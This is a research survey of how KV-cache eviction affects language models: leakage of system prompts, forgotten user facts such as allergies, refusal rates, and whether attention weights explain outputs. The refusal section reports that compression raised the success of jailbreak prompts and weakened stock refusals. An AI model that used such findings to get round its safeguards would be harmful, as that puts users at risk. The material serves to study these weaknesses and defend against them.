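The average improvement is always positive, but sometimes too small to be convincing. H2O with fair eviction improved by 0.006 on Llama, with a reported variation of 0.013. The whitelist helped H2O much more clearly on Qwen, improving it by 0.114 with a variation of 0.033.

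For policies that use attention, fair eviction also changes the scores, because it counts only attention from queries within the same instruction. The table doesn't separate this effect from the effect of equal shares. Both remedies also require a developer to do manual work, either choosing the words for a whitelist or marking where each instruction begins and ends. Above a ratio of 0.7, the whitelisted words alone no longer fit in the cache.

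Fair eviction helped StreamingLLM mainly when the defence came first. Chen and colleagues tested six settings between ordinary and fair eviction at ten compression ratios. For each setting, they counted the ratios at which no other setting gave both lower leakage and higher accuracy. With the defence first, the count was two for ordinary eviction and seven for fair eviction. With the directive first, it was seven for ordinary eviction and eight for fair eviction. This fits the bias explanation, because StreamingLLM already protects a defence at the end of the prompt.

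### Facts a user mentions in passing

A conversation can also contain facts that matter only several turns later. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 100 conversations of 30 rounds each. The user mentions two facts, such as a drug allergy or an emergency contact, in rounds 3 and 16, among everyday requests about the weather or shopping. With the full cache, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97% of the facts when asked about them. When the researchers evicted 80% of the cache before asking, it recalled 1% with SnapKV and none with H2O or StreamingLLM.

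Tokens were evicted in blocks of eight, and each conversation had about 161 blocks. A 20% budget keeps 32 blocks, but the first and most recent tokens take up about 25, which leaves seven to be chosen by score. H2O ranked the blocks containing the health facts between 16th and 59th, so none fitted in the remaining seven places. The table shows how recall returned as the budget grew.

| Budget | Blocks chosen by score | Facts recalled with H2O |
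|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 7 | 0% |
| 40% | 39 | 43% |
| 60% | 71 | 80% |
| 80% | 103 | 96.5% |

Accumulated attention identified the facts to some extent. H2O ranked them at about the 70th percentile of all blocks, while SnapKV's score ranked them at the 38th. But Zhu and colleagues selected one set of blocks for the whole model, which they acknowledge probably understates what policies that choose separately for each head can do.

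In 196 of 198 failures, the model asked the user for the lost information again instead of making it up, and it never named a different drug or contact. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model's honesty and warn that no eviction policy guarantees it. They also found no significant drop in performance on four standard long-context benchmarks, including RULER and LongBench, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

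*Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) reports large losses in factual question answering, but only for some compression methods. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 54.4 on five tasks with its full cache. With the cache compressed eightfold, the averages for five methods ranged from 1.6 to 52.0. On Natural Questions, one of the five tasks, two methods reduced the score from 68.0 to 0.0, while another kept it at 52.0. The individual task scores are all multiples of 4, which suggests only 25 questions per task, but a fall from 68.0 to 0.0 is still far too large to be chance. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the model gave false answers or none.

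Eviction may do more damage in a long conversation than in these tests, because a policy may have to evict tokens again after each turn. *FlowKV* (2025) identifies repeated compression of early turns as a primary cause of forgetting. If a policy keeps half of what remains of the first turn each time, an eighth is left after three rounds. Zhu and colleagues evicted tokens only once, which they describe as an optimistic simplification.

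Training the eviction policy may prevent much of the loss. With a budget of 512 tokens, DBTrimKV, a learned policy described in *Make Each Token Count* (2026), beat the full cache by 14% in conversations about images. However, the policy had been trained on similar conversations, while the model it was compared with had no such training. The comparison therefore shows that a small cache can support good answers over several turns, but not that eviction improved them.

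### Refusals

Evidence on whether eviction makes models comply with harmful requests is mixed. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 harmful requests after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. In the main test, the cache kept the first four tokens and the last 30% of the prompt. They scored each reply by searching for stock refusal phrases and by using a classifier, a model trained to recognise whether a reply complies. The table shows the percentage of refusals.

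| Test | Phrases, full cache | Phrases, 30% kept | Classifier, full cache | Classifier, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, first and last tokens | 98.0 | 80.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first and last tokens, official HarmBench requests | 91.0 | 86.5 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, first and last tokens | 96.0 | 39.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

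In the main test, Qwen kept refusing but used the stock phrases less often. In the 56 cases where the classifier and the phrase search gave different results, a human annotator agreed with the classifier 53 times. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions stayed at 50%. Refusals actually declined slightly on the official requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts, by 4.5 points as measured by the classifier.

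These tests challenge refusal only weakly, because the harmful request is at the end of the prompt and stays in the cache. A model that has learned to refuse such requests may be able to do so without the rest of the context.

*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) found a larger effect with prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The tests used FastKV, which selects a quarter of the tokens by attention and passes only those to later layers, so it does more than evict cache entries. The attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 44.0% of the time with the full cache and 50.6% with FastKV. For attacks developed on another model, the success rate rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

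Ni and Lao suggest that the disguise around a harmful request attracts most of the attention, so FastKV drops much of the request and leaves the later layers with too little evidence of harm to refuse. They also describe RobustKV, a defence that evicts the least-attended tokens. These tend to contain the harmful request, and removing them is meant to stop the model from carrying it out. Dropping similar tokens might therefore weaken refusal or prevent compliance, depending on how much of the request survives. They cite a finding that SnapKV barely changes the success rate of such attacks.

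### Other explanations for the losses

If a model behaves differently after low-scoring tokens are dropped, those tokens may have had influence that the score missed. Failures under StreamingLLM and in the refusal tests that kept only the first and last tokens can't support this inference, because those policies choose tokens by position rather than score. The best evidence is that H2O lost the health facts and that it did better on Qwen when the cache had to keep 13 words of the defence.

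The cache budget was large enough for most of the facts and too small only when the ranking put them behind less useful blocks. Zhu and colleagues blame the budget for the forgotten facts, since recall returned when they enlarged the cache. But the model recalled 83% of the facts with the same 32 blocks when SnapKV could use the question to score tokens. The whitelist also improved behaviour without enlarging the cache.

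Eviction can also disrupt the model's information about word order. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key by an angle that depends on the position, so the dot product of one token's query and another's key reflects the distance between them. If a policy keeps 200 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt and the software numbers the next token 201, a kept token from position 900 appears to come after the new one. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (Poudel, 2025) reports that such disruption can severely damage Llama-3-8B's replies even when a policy keeps 99% of the tokens. The conversations it tested exceeded the model's limit of 8,192 tokens, and quality falls beyond that limit even without eviction.

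Zhu and colleagues kept every surviving token at its original position, so changes in token position do not explain the forgotten facts. Such changes are also unlikely to explain the benefit of the whitelist, since the policies evicted the same number of tokens with and without it.

The change in Qwen's refusals is harder to trace to particular tokens. Without filler in the prompt, Qwen used stock refusal phrases in 97% of its replies, with either the full or the reduced cache. When the prompt included filler and the cache evicted most of it, the figure was 80.5%. Missing information can't explain the difference, because the filler contained nothing the model needed. The drop also occurred without the system prompt. But keeping 64 initial tokens instead of four raised the figure to 87.5%, which suggests that part of the drop came from losing the start of the prompt.

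A model can stop refusing some requests even when every token stays in the cache. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, stored keys and values at low precision and found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. A drop in refusals after eviction is therefore weak evidence that the evicted tokens contained something essential to refusing.

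Tokens that are harmless to remove individually may also be important together. The defence has two commands, one telling the model not to disclose its instructions and another telling it not to include them in its response. Removing either command might change nothing because the other still forbids the leak, but removing both could leave the model with no reason to refuse.

None of these experiments separates the effect of dropping many tokens together from the effect of dropping a single token. The whitelist shows that 13 words matter when the cache has lost much of the surrounding text. To find out whether any one of them matters by itself, researchers would have to evict it from an otherwise full cache and compare the replies.

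## Can a token shape the output after it has been dropped?

Evicting one token from an otherwise full cache would leave part of its influence in place. During prefill, all later tokens in the prompt could attend to it, and their stored keys and values may carry information from it. A model can therefore answer well without a token's cache entry even if that token shaped the answer.

Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and each token's vector is a single number, which is also its value. The prompt contains tokens A and B, which start at 10 and 0. C is the first token the model processes after prefill, and its attention weight on A is zero in both layers.

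1. In layer 1, B gives A a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4. This adds 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 to B.
2. In layer 2, C gives B a weight of 0.5 and itself the other 0.5. It receives 0.5 × 6 = 3 from B.

If a policy evicts A after prefill, C still receives 3, because the cache already holds B's value for layer 2. If the user deletes A from the prompt, B can attend only to itself, so it stays at 0 and passes nothing to C. But deletion doesn't always change the output. If B had also started at 10, layer 1 would have added 10 to it with or without A.

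### Three kinds of removal

Researchers can remove a token by deleting its text from the prompt, blocking all attention to it throughout the computation, or evicting its cache entry after prefill.

| Removal | Can later prompt tokens read A? | Can the answer's tokens read A? | What C receives from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Deleting A's text | No | No | 0 |
| Blocking attention to A | No | No | 0 |
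| Evicting A after prefill | Yes | Only through other tokens | 3 |

Deleting token A measures what the model would have done with a different prompt. It also shifts every later token one position earlier and may leave the sentence ungrammatical, and either change can affect the output. Blocking attention to A avoids this because the text and positions stay the same. If no later token can attend to A in any layer, no information from A can reach them, so blocking has the same effect as deleting A and leaving a gap in the position numbers.

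Evicting A measures only what the model would still have read from it directly. If blocking A changes the answer a lot and evicting it changes nothing, other tokens already carried the information the model needed from A. A test can't detect eviction after prefill if the question is in the prompt and the answer is one token long, because the model chooses that token at the end of prefill.

### Following information between tokens

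Researchers can also block attention only at certain layers and positions, which helps locate where information moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple"). They stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", within a window of 9 layers in GPT-2, which has 48, or 5 layers in GPT-J, which has 28.

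Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct word by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", reduced that probability by 35–45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

By the time the last position attends to the subject, the subject's final token holds much more information than its own meaning. Geva and colleagues converted its vector into a ranking of words and measured what share of the top 50, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel" and "Stark". Most of this information came from the part of the early layers that processes each token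 separately. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more at this position in Qwen-based models, so how the token acquires its information varies between model families.

Knockout can miss information that has already moved to another token. If layer 5 copies information from token A to token B, blocking attention to A in layers 20 to 28 may have no effect. Redundancy causes a similar problem, because removing one component may change little if another does the same job (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). So if blocking one route leaves the output unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the token was unimportant.

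### Label words as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) come close to comparing eviction with deletion directly. They gave models a few solved examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", and then a new text to classify. They hypothesized that each label word collects information from its example in the early layers, and that the last position reads this information from the label words in the later layers.

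The first experiment blocked the label words from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's predictions considerably. Doing it in the last five made almost no difference, and neither did blocking randomly chosen other words. This is what the hypothesis predicts, because by the last layers the label words have already collected the information from the earlier text.

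They then replaced the examples with the stored vectors of only the label words and formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The model had computed these vectors while reading the full examples, so this is equivalent to evicting everything else. For comparison, they gave the model the same words as plain text, without the reviews. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four classification tasks. Guessing evenly among the labels would score about 29%.

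| What the model has of the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90 | 56.82 |
| Stored vectors of label and formatting words | 45.04 | 55.59 |
| The same words as plain text | 38.77 | 40.83 |
| Stored vectors of formatting words and random other words | 39.96 | 31.51 |
| The best of 20 such random sets | 41.72 | 52.34 |

GPT-J loses 1.2 points when it keeps only the stored vectors of the label words, and 16.0 when it reads only the label words as text. The reviews therefore contributed to its answers, although it hardly needed their cache entries once the label words' vectors were stored. Part of the 16.0-point loss may arise because a prompt with labels but no reviews is unusual input. GPT2-XL loses 6.9 points even with the stored vectors, so its label words captured less of the information it needed than GPT-J's did.

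Tokens other than label words also carry this information. The best of the 20 random sets brought GPT-J to 52.34%, but Wang and colleagues chose that set because it best reproduced the model's original predictions, so its score overstates how well a typical random set does.

The model usually chose the label word that received more attention from the last position in the deeper layers. An eviction policy that ranked tokens by this attention would tend to keep the label words and drop the reviews. The label words were useful largely because of the reviews before them, but under this policy they would seem to be the tokens that mattered.

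### Separators as summaries

Punctuation may play a similar role in ordinary text. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) noticed that full stops, commas and line breaks receive a lot of attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and proposed that each one holds a summary of the words before it. Their method keeps the first three tokens, all separators and the 256 most recent tokens. The same restriction applies during prefill, so a distant token can't attend directly to the words of an earlier sentence. It can still attend to the separator at the end of that sentence, which attended to those words when they were among the 256 most recent tokens.

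On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the model scored 77.18% with this method, which used 47% of the cache, and 77.79% with full attention. StreamingLLM, which used the space for additional recent tokens instead of separators, scored 70.89% at the same cache size. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 64.68% with this method, 65.72% with full attention and 63.39% with StreamingLLM, although StreamingLLM had a larger cache than this method there.

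Separators thus hold something useful, but these tests can't show that it is a summary of the text. The mathematics prompts began with eight solved examples, and most of the actual question was probably within the latest 256 tokens. Full stops and line breaks can also be attention sinks, which a head may need regardless of what information they carry. Chen and colleagues offer two better pieces of evidence. Keeping separators worked much better than keeping tokens at fixed intervals. When they hid a sentence in a long text, SepLLM retrieved it in most cases, while StreamingLLM could not do the task. A sink that held no information about the sentence could not have helped SepLLM retrieve it.

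In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that models differ widely in how much they depend on punctuation tokens. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to judge statements such as "Harry is round" from a list of facts and rules. Then, one layer at a time, they set to zero either the vectors of all full stops and question marks or all the other vectors. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good performance in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

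Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was sufficient on its own in the last five layers. Because it comes at the end of the question, it may simply hold the answer by then. Full stops are a clearer test of summaries. Chauhan and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and replaced the vector of the first full stop in one with the corresponding vector from the other. For example, they gave "Dave is nice." the full stop vector from "Ben is purple." and asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the other prompt about 60% of the time when they swapped the vectors at layer 4, but only about 20% of the time at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had little effect on Gemma. So in some models a full stop carries information about its sentence, but only for a few layers.

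*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) tests deleting tokens from the text instead of evicting them from the cache. It reports that removing commas and common function words such as articles consistently lowered scores on MMLU and on a long-context test, even when only tokens that seemed irrelevant were removed. The model may have lost tokens that would have stored information about their neighbours, or it may have performed worse because the text was unnatural. Evicting the same tokens after prefill would help to separate these explanations.

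Information stored in other tokens doesn't always make up for eviction. Users mentioned allergies and emergency contacts in passing, and many later tokens could have stored these details, but the model could not recall any of them under H2O's smallest budget. Later tokens may store enough about a review to indicate whether it was positive, but not the exact name of a drug before any question about it appears.

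### Attention rollout

Attention weights alone can give a rough estimate of indirect influence. In the two-layer example, B takes 0.6 of its layer-1 attention output from A, and C takes 0.5 of its layer-2 output from B. Multiplying the two gives A an indirect share of 0.3, even though C does not attend to A.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, applies this calculation to the whole model. It multiplies the attention weights along each path from one token to another and adds up the products. It does this by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the layers' attention matrices together.

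Each layer adds its attention output to the vector a token already has, so rollout must also count the content each token keeps. Abnar and Zuidema do this by halving every attention weight and adding 0.5 to the weight each token gives itself. In the example, B's weight on A becomes 0.3 and C's weight on B becomes 0.25, so A's share falls to 0.075. If C had also given A a weight of 0.2 in layer 1, C would take 0.1 from A in that layer and keep 0.75 of its own content in layer 2. This second path would add another 0.075, bringing A's share to 0.15.

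"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout on a small six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The test replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with the rankings from attention. In the first layer, ordinary attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects. In layers 2 to 4, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.10, presumably because each position's vector by then contained information from many words. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for ordinary weights and 0.71 for rollout.

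Rollout is less reliable in models that generate text. The test model let every token attend to every other, but Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the start of the text when tokens can attend only to earlier ones. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on such models with SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect on the output.

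The calculation also leaves out most of what a transformer does. It tracks shares of attention but not the contents of the value vectors, so a sink with a value near zero can receive a large share while contributing almost nothing. We can't tell from a share of 0.3 whether the layer-2 head reads the part of B's vector that came from A, or whether later layers cancel it. The same path also gets a share of either 0.3 or 0.075, depending on the rule for counting a token's existing content. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention links tokens, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

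### Ranking tokens by a random walk

PRKV, the eviction policy that Kim and Park propose, also follows chains of attention. It adapts PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. PRKV models a walker that moves from token to token. At each step, with probability 0.85, the walker follows one of the current token's attention links, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. Otherwise it jumps to a token drawn from the starting distribution, which is weighted towards the most recent tokens. PRKV calculates the probability that the walker is at each token after three steps.

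Suppose the weights in the earlier example all belonged to one layer, A's attention weight on itself was 1, and the walker started at C and returned there on every jump. After three steps, its probability of being at A would be 0.38, compared with 0.30 for B and 0.32 for C. A would rank highest even though C's attention weight on A is 0.

Unlike rollout, PRKV computes its walk within a single layer and a single key-value head, so its chains do not trace the actual movement of information. When C attends to B in a given layer, it receives B's value from before B attended to A in that layer, so information needs two layers to travel from A through B to C. If B already contains the relevant information from A, that is a reason to keep B rather than A. The walk is useful for eviction only if it helps predict which tokens later queries will attend to directly.

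Kim and Park tested this in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on essays by Paul Graham. At 25 points in each of five passages, they ranked the preceding tokens by a random walk and by the current query's direct attention. They compared both rankings with the attention those tokens received from later queries. The random walk identified more of the tokens that later received high attention than direct attention did. Evicting tokens by the random-walk ranking also changed the next-token probabilities less than evicting them by direct attention, recency or word frequency, or at random.

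Direct attention was a weak baseline because it used only one query's weights. The walk started from the same weights but then followed those of other queries, so it used more data. Kim and Park did not compare the walk with H2O's accumulated score, which also combines many queries, so their test doesn't show whether following chains is better than adding up the same weights.

The full policy multiplies each token's probability, plus a small constant, by the length of its value vector. It has two versions:

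- **PRKV** confines the walk to a recent window and one landmark token from each earlier chunk of 64 tokens. All other tokens have a probability of zero, so only their value length affects their rank.
- **PRKV-GLB** includes every cached token and links two tokens if the same recent queries attend to both.

With an 8,192-token prompt and the 64-token window used for LongBench, the walk in the first version reaches only about 190 tokens. That version ranks the other 98% solely by the length of their value vectors.

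The table compares the better of the two versions with the best of five other policies on LongBench. The five include SnapKV, TOVA and Expected Attention, but not H2O.

| Cache removed | Llama-3.1-8B, PRKV | Best other | Qwen3-8B, PRKV | Best other | Gemma-3-12B, PRKV | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.35 | 45.35 | 47.27 | 47.27 | 49.79 | 49.79 |
| 10% | 45.72 | 45.91 | 47.74 | 48.08 | 49.76 | 49.65 |
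| 25% | 47.50 | 47.56 | 48.56 | 48.87 | 49.60 | 49.36 |
| 50% | 47.47 | 47.11 | 48.92 | 48.46 | 47.89 | 47.58 |
| 75% | 44.40 | 44.03 | 46.26 | 45.42 | 44.17 | 44.36 |
| 90% | 36.88 | 35.79 | 39.09 | 37.19 | 37.55 | 38.39 |

One of the two PRKV versions came first in 9 of the 15 settings. This count favors PRKV because it uses the better version in each setting. Against the same five policies, the first version alone would have won 6 settings and PRKV-GLB alone 8. Expected Attention won with 10% and 25% removed on both Llama and Qwen. On Gemma, SnapKV won with 75% removed and TOVA with 90%. Most winning margins were below half a point.

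Much of the performance comes from the value vectors. With half of Qwen's cache removed, the first version scored 48.92, value length alone scored 48.53, and the random walk alone scored 41.24. With 10% or 25% removed, value length alone did better than the combination. The walk made a clearer difference with 90% removed, when value length alone scored 35.17, compared with 37.59 for PRKV and 39.09 for PRKV-GLB.

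An isolated fact is hard for any method that relies on links between tokens. When Kim and Park hid a sentence in a long text and removed half the cache, the first version retrieved the sentence less reliably if it was in the first tenth of the text. They suggest that the landmarks may not represent such a sentence well, or that few recent tokens link to it. PRKV-GLB retrieved it more consistently.

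## Do attention weights identify the tokens that cause an output?

Attention rollout and PRKV combine attention weights in different ways, but both assume that the weights indicate which tokens matter. Researchers have debated this assumption since 2019. The first experiments used small text classifiers. Later ones removed parts of a language model's context and checked whether the attention weights had predicted the effect. Whether they did depended on the model and on how the weights from its heads were combined.

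### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these models were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and give each word a vector. A single attention step takes a weighted average of the vectors, and the model bases its prediction on that average.

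To test the first expectation, they removed each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.30 therefore means the rankings agree on 65% of pairs. They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The table shows average correlations with attention for five of the datasets. The simple model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention step.

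| Texts | Recurrent model, word removal | Recurrent model, gradients | Simple model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| World news articles | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Baseball posts | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Records of diabetes patients | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Across all the datasets, the average correlation between attention weights and the effect of removing words ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The simple model's correlations were much higher. This may be because the recurrent model's vector at each word also contains information about the words around it, so the weight on that vector does not apply to that word alone.

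Attention can identify the most important words even when Kendall's τ is low. Suppose a text has 100 words, and the rankings by attention and by importance put the same 20 words at the top but order the words within each group at random. The rankings agree on all 1,600 pairs of a top word and a lower one, and on about half of the other 3,350 pairs. This gives a τ of about 0.32, although an eviction policy that keeps the 20 words with the most attention would keep exactly the right ones.

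Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower the correlation, and that agreement may be strong only for the top words. They doubt that this explains their results, because word removal and gradients agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, usually by more than 0.2. But both measure how the output responds to a change in the input, so they may agree even on how to rank unimportant words.

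To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and found that the prediction often barely changed. They also searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words decide that classification.

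Mixing of information between words could also explain this result. If the vector at "was" already contains much of the information from "waste", moving attention from one to the other changes little. In that case, "waste" could still be the word that caused the prediction.

### Removing the most-attended inputs

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether a vector's attention weight predicts the effect of removing that vector from the attention step. They did not examine how information from different words had mixed in the vectors. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, which is what eviction does in a single head.

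Their main model sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. It applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they removed weights only from the second step. Removing the highest sentence weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights were usually similar.

However, removing one sentence often had nearly the same effect as removing the other, even when their attention weights differed by 0.4. In 84% to 90% of cases on the four datasets, the predicted class stayed the same whichever sentence was removed. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same class, so the model can lose any one of them.

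They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often needed fewer removals than a random order, but it needed more than ranking by gradients, which here measure how the model's confidence in its decision responds to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts.

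Attention weights score lower on this test than they would on a test of eviction. Suppose a negative review contains one sentence of praise, and the model gives that sentence a large weight. Removing it makes the model more certain that the review is negative, so the predicted class cannot change. Attention ranks the sentence near the top, while a gradient ranks it near the bottom because a gradient has a sign. Attention's ranking lowers its score on this test, but an eviction policy should keep the sentence, because losing it would change the model's probabilities.

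### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time and kept the rest of the model fixed, which may produce weights that no trained model would.

They proposed four tests, again on recurrent networks:

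- **Uniform weights.** Give every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, and the weights can't explain much.
- **Random seeds.** Train the same model several times from different random starting points, to learn how much attention weights vary anyway.
- **Frozen weights.** Take the attention weights from a trained model and use them, unchanged, in a diagnostic model. Weights that capture something real about the words should be useful there.
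- **Adversarial training.** Train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention weights, instead of altering the weights afterwards.

Wiegreffe and Pinter could find reliable alternative weights, but these did poorly in the diagnostic. The weights that training normally produces therefore contain something that the alternatives lack, even when both lead to the same predictions. They conclude that the earlier work does not disprove the usefulness of attention for explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention does explain predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises their position as the view that attention is one explanation of a prediction but not the only one.

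### What carries over to language models

In these classifiers, the recurrent network had already moved information between words before the attention step, so the model sometimes didn't need selective attention. In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so the context can affect the answer only through attention weights. The weights therefore can't be irrelevant as a whole, although those of a particular head may be.

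The mixing of information and the redundancy between different parts of a text do carry over. There is more mixing in a model with dozens of attention layers than in one with a single attention step.

A language model gives each token a separate weight in every head, whereas a classifier with one attention step gives each word only one weight. The result of a test on a language model may therefore also depend on how researchers combine the weights.

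### The formal argument

We can also show mathematically that different attention weights in a transformer can give the same output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. We therefore can't work out the weights from the output alone.

When the context is long enough, different sets of attention weights can give the same output. If a value vector has *d* entries, matching the output puts *d* conditions on the weights, and the rule that they sum to 1 adds one more. With more than *d* + 1 tokens, there are more weights than conditions, so infinitely many sets of weights meet them all. For a head with 128 entries per value vector, this happens with any text of at least 130 tokens. Some researchers have taken this as a reason to doubt that attention weights explain anything.

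Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reply that only part of each set of weights affects the output, and that an explanation needs only that part. They call it efficient attention and calculate it by projecting the weights to remove every component that changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights. All sets of weights that give the same output then have the same efficient attention. In the example, both sets become ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓.

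Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is always a probability distribution, with no negative weights. This is false even for three tokens. With the same values, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still sum to 1 and give the right output of 0.03, but a weight of −0.15 can't be read as a share. The proof is correct for two tokens but fails when it extends the result to longer texts. The method still produces a unique set of numbers for each output, but they aren't as easy to interpret as Naim and Asher wanted.

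Naim and Asher tested the idea on classifiers of Wiegreffe and Pinter's design, not on transformers. Replacing the original weights with the efficient ones left the predictions almost unchanged on four datasets, as the mathematics implies. Inverting the weights, so that each weight *a* became 1 − *a*, gave different efficient attention and clearly different predictions, but this change is so drastic that it would be surprising if the predictions had stayed the same. They also found that efficient weights tend to be nearly uniform, which makes them less useful for picking out a few important tokens.

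The part they remove matters for eviction. The table shows the example after the head loses the third token and rescales the remaining weights.

| Weights | Output | Output without the third token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Efficient attention: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 0.50 |

The first two sets of weights give the same output but have different deletion effects, and efficient attention predicts neither effect. So the existence of alternative weights is not a reason to avoid using the actual weights to predict deletion effects, though experiments are needed to determine how well they do so.

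### Removing parts of the context at random

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments on language models to find which parts of a context cause a model to write a statement. Those parts may not support the statement. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it.

Their method, also called ContextCite, works as follows:

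1. The model answers a question using the full context, which the method divides into sentences.
2. The method deletes a random selection of sentences. Each has a one in two chance of being included.
3. It computes the probability that the model would write the same answer from the shortened context.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 between 32 and 256 times.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sentences were present. The coefficient of each sentence is its score.

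A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so effects on it don't simply add up. ContextCite therefore predicts log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no such limits. The table gives an example with two sentences, A and B.

| Sentences present | Probability of the answer | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| A only | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.25 | −1.1 |

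On the transformed scale, removing A always lowers the value by 2.2 and removing B always lowers it by 1.1, so a linear model fits exactly. Linear models don't fit real contexts exactly, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that they often predict the effects well.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, also sets most coefficients to zero, which suits the data because only a handful of sentences usually matter for any one statement, even in a long context. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the effect.

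Random deletion can also detect redundancy that removing one sentence at a time would miss. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.90 if at least one is present and 0.10 if neither is. Removing only one leaves the probability at 0.90, so both would score 0. But random deletion removes both in a quarter of the rounds, so a plain linear fit gives each a score of 2.2.

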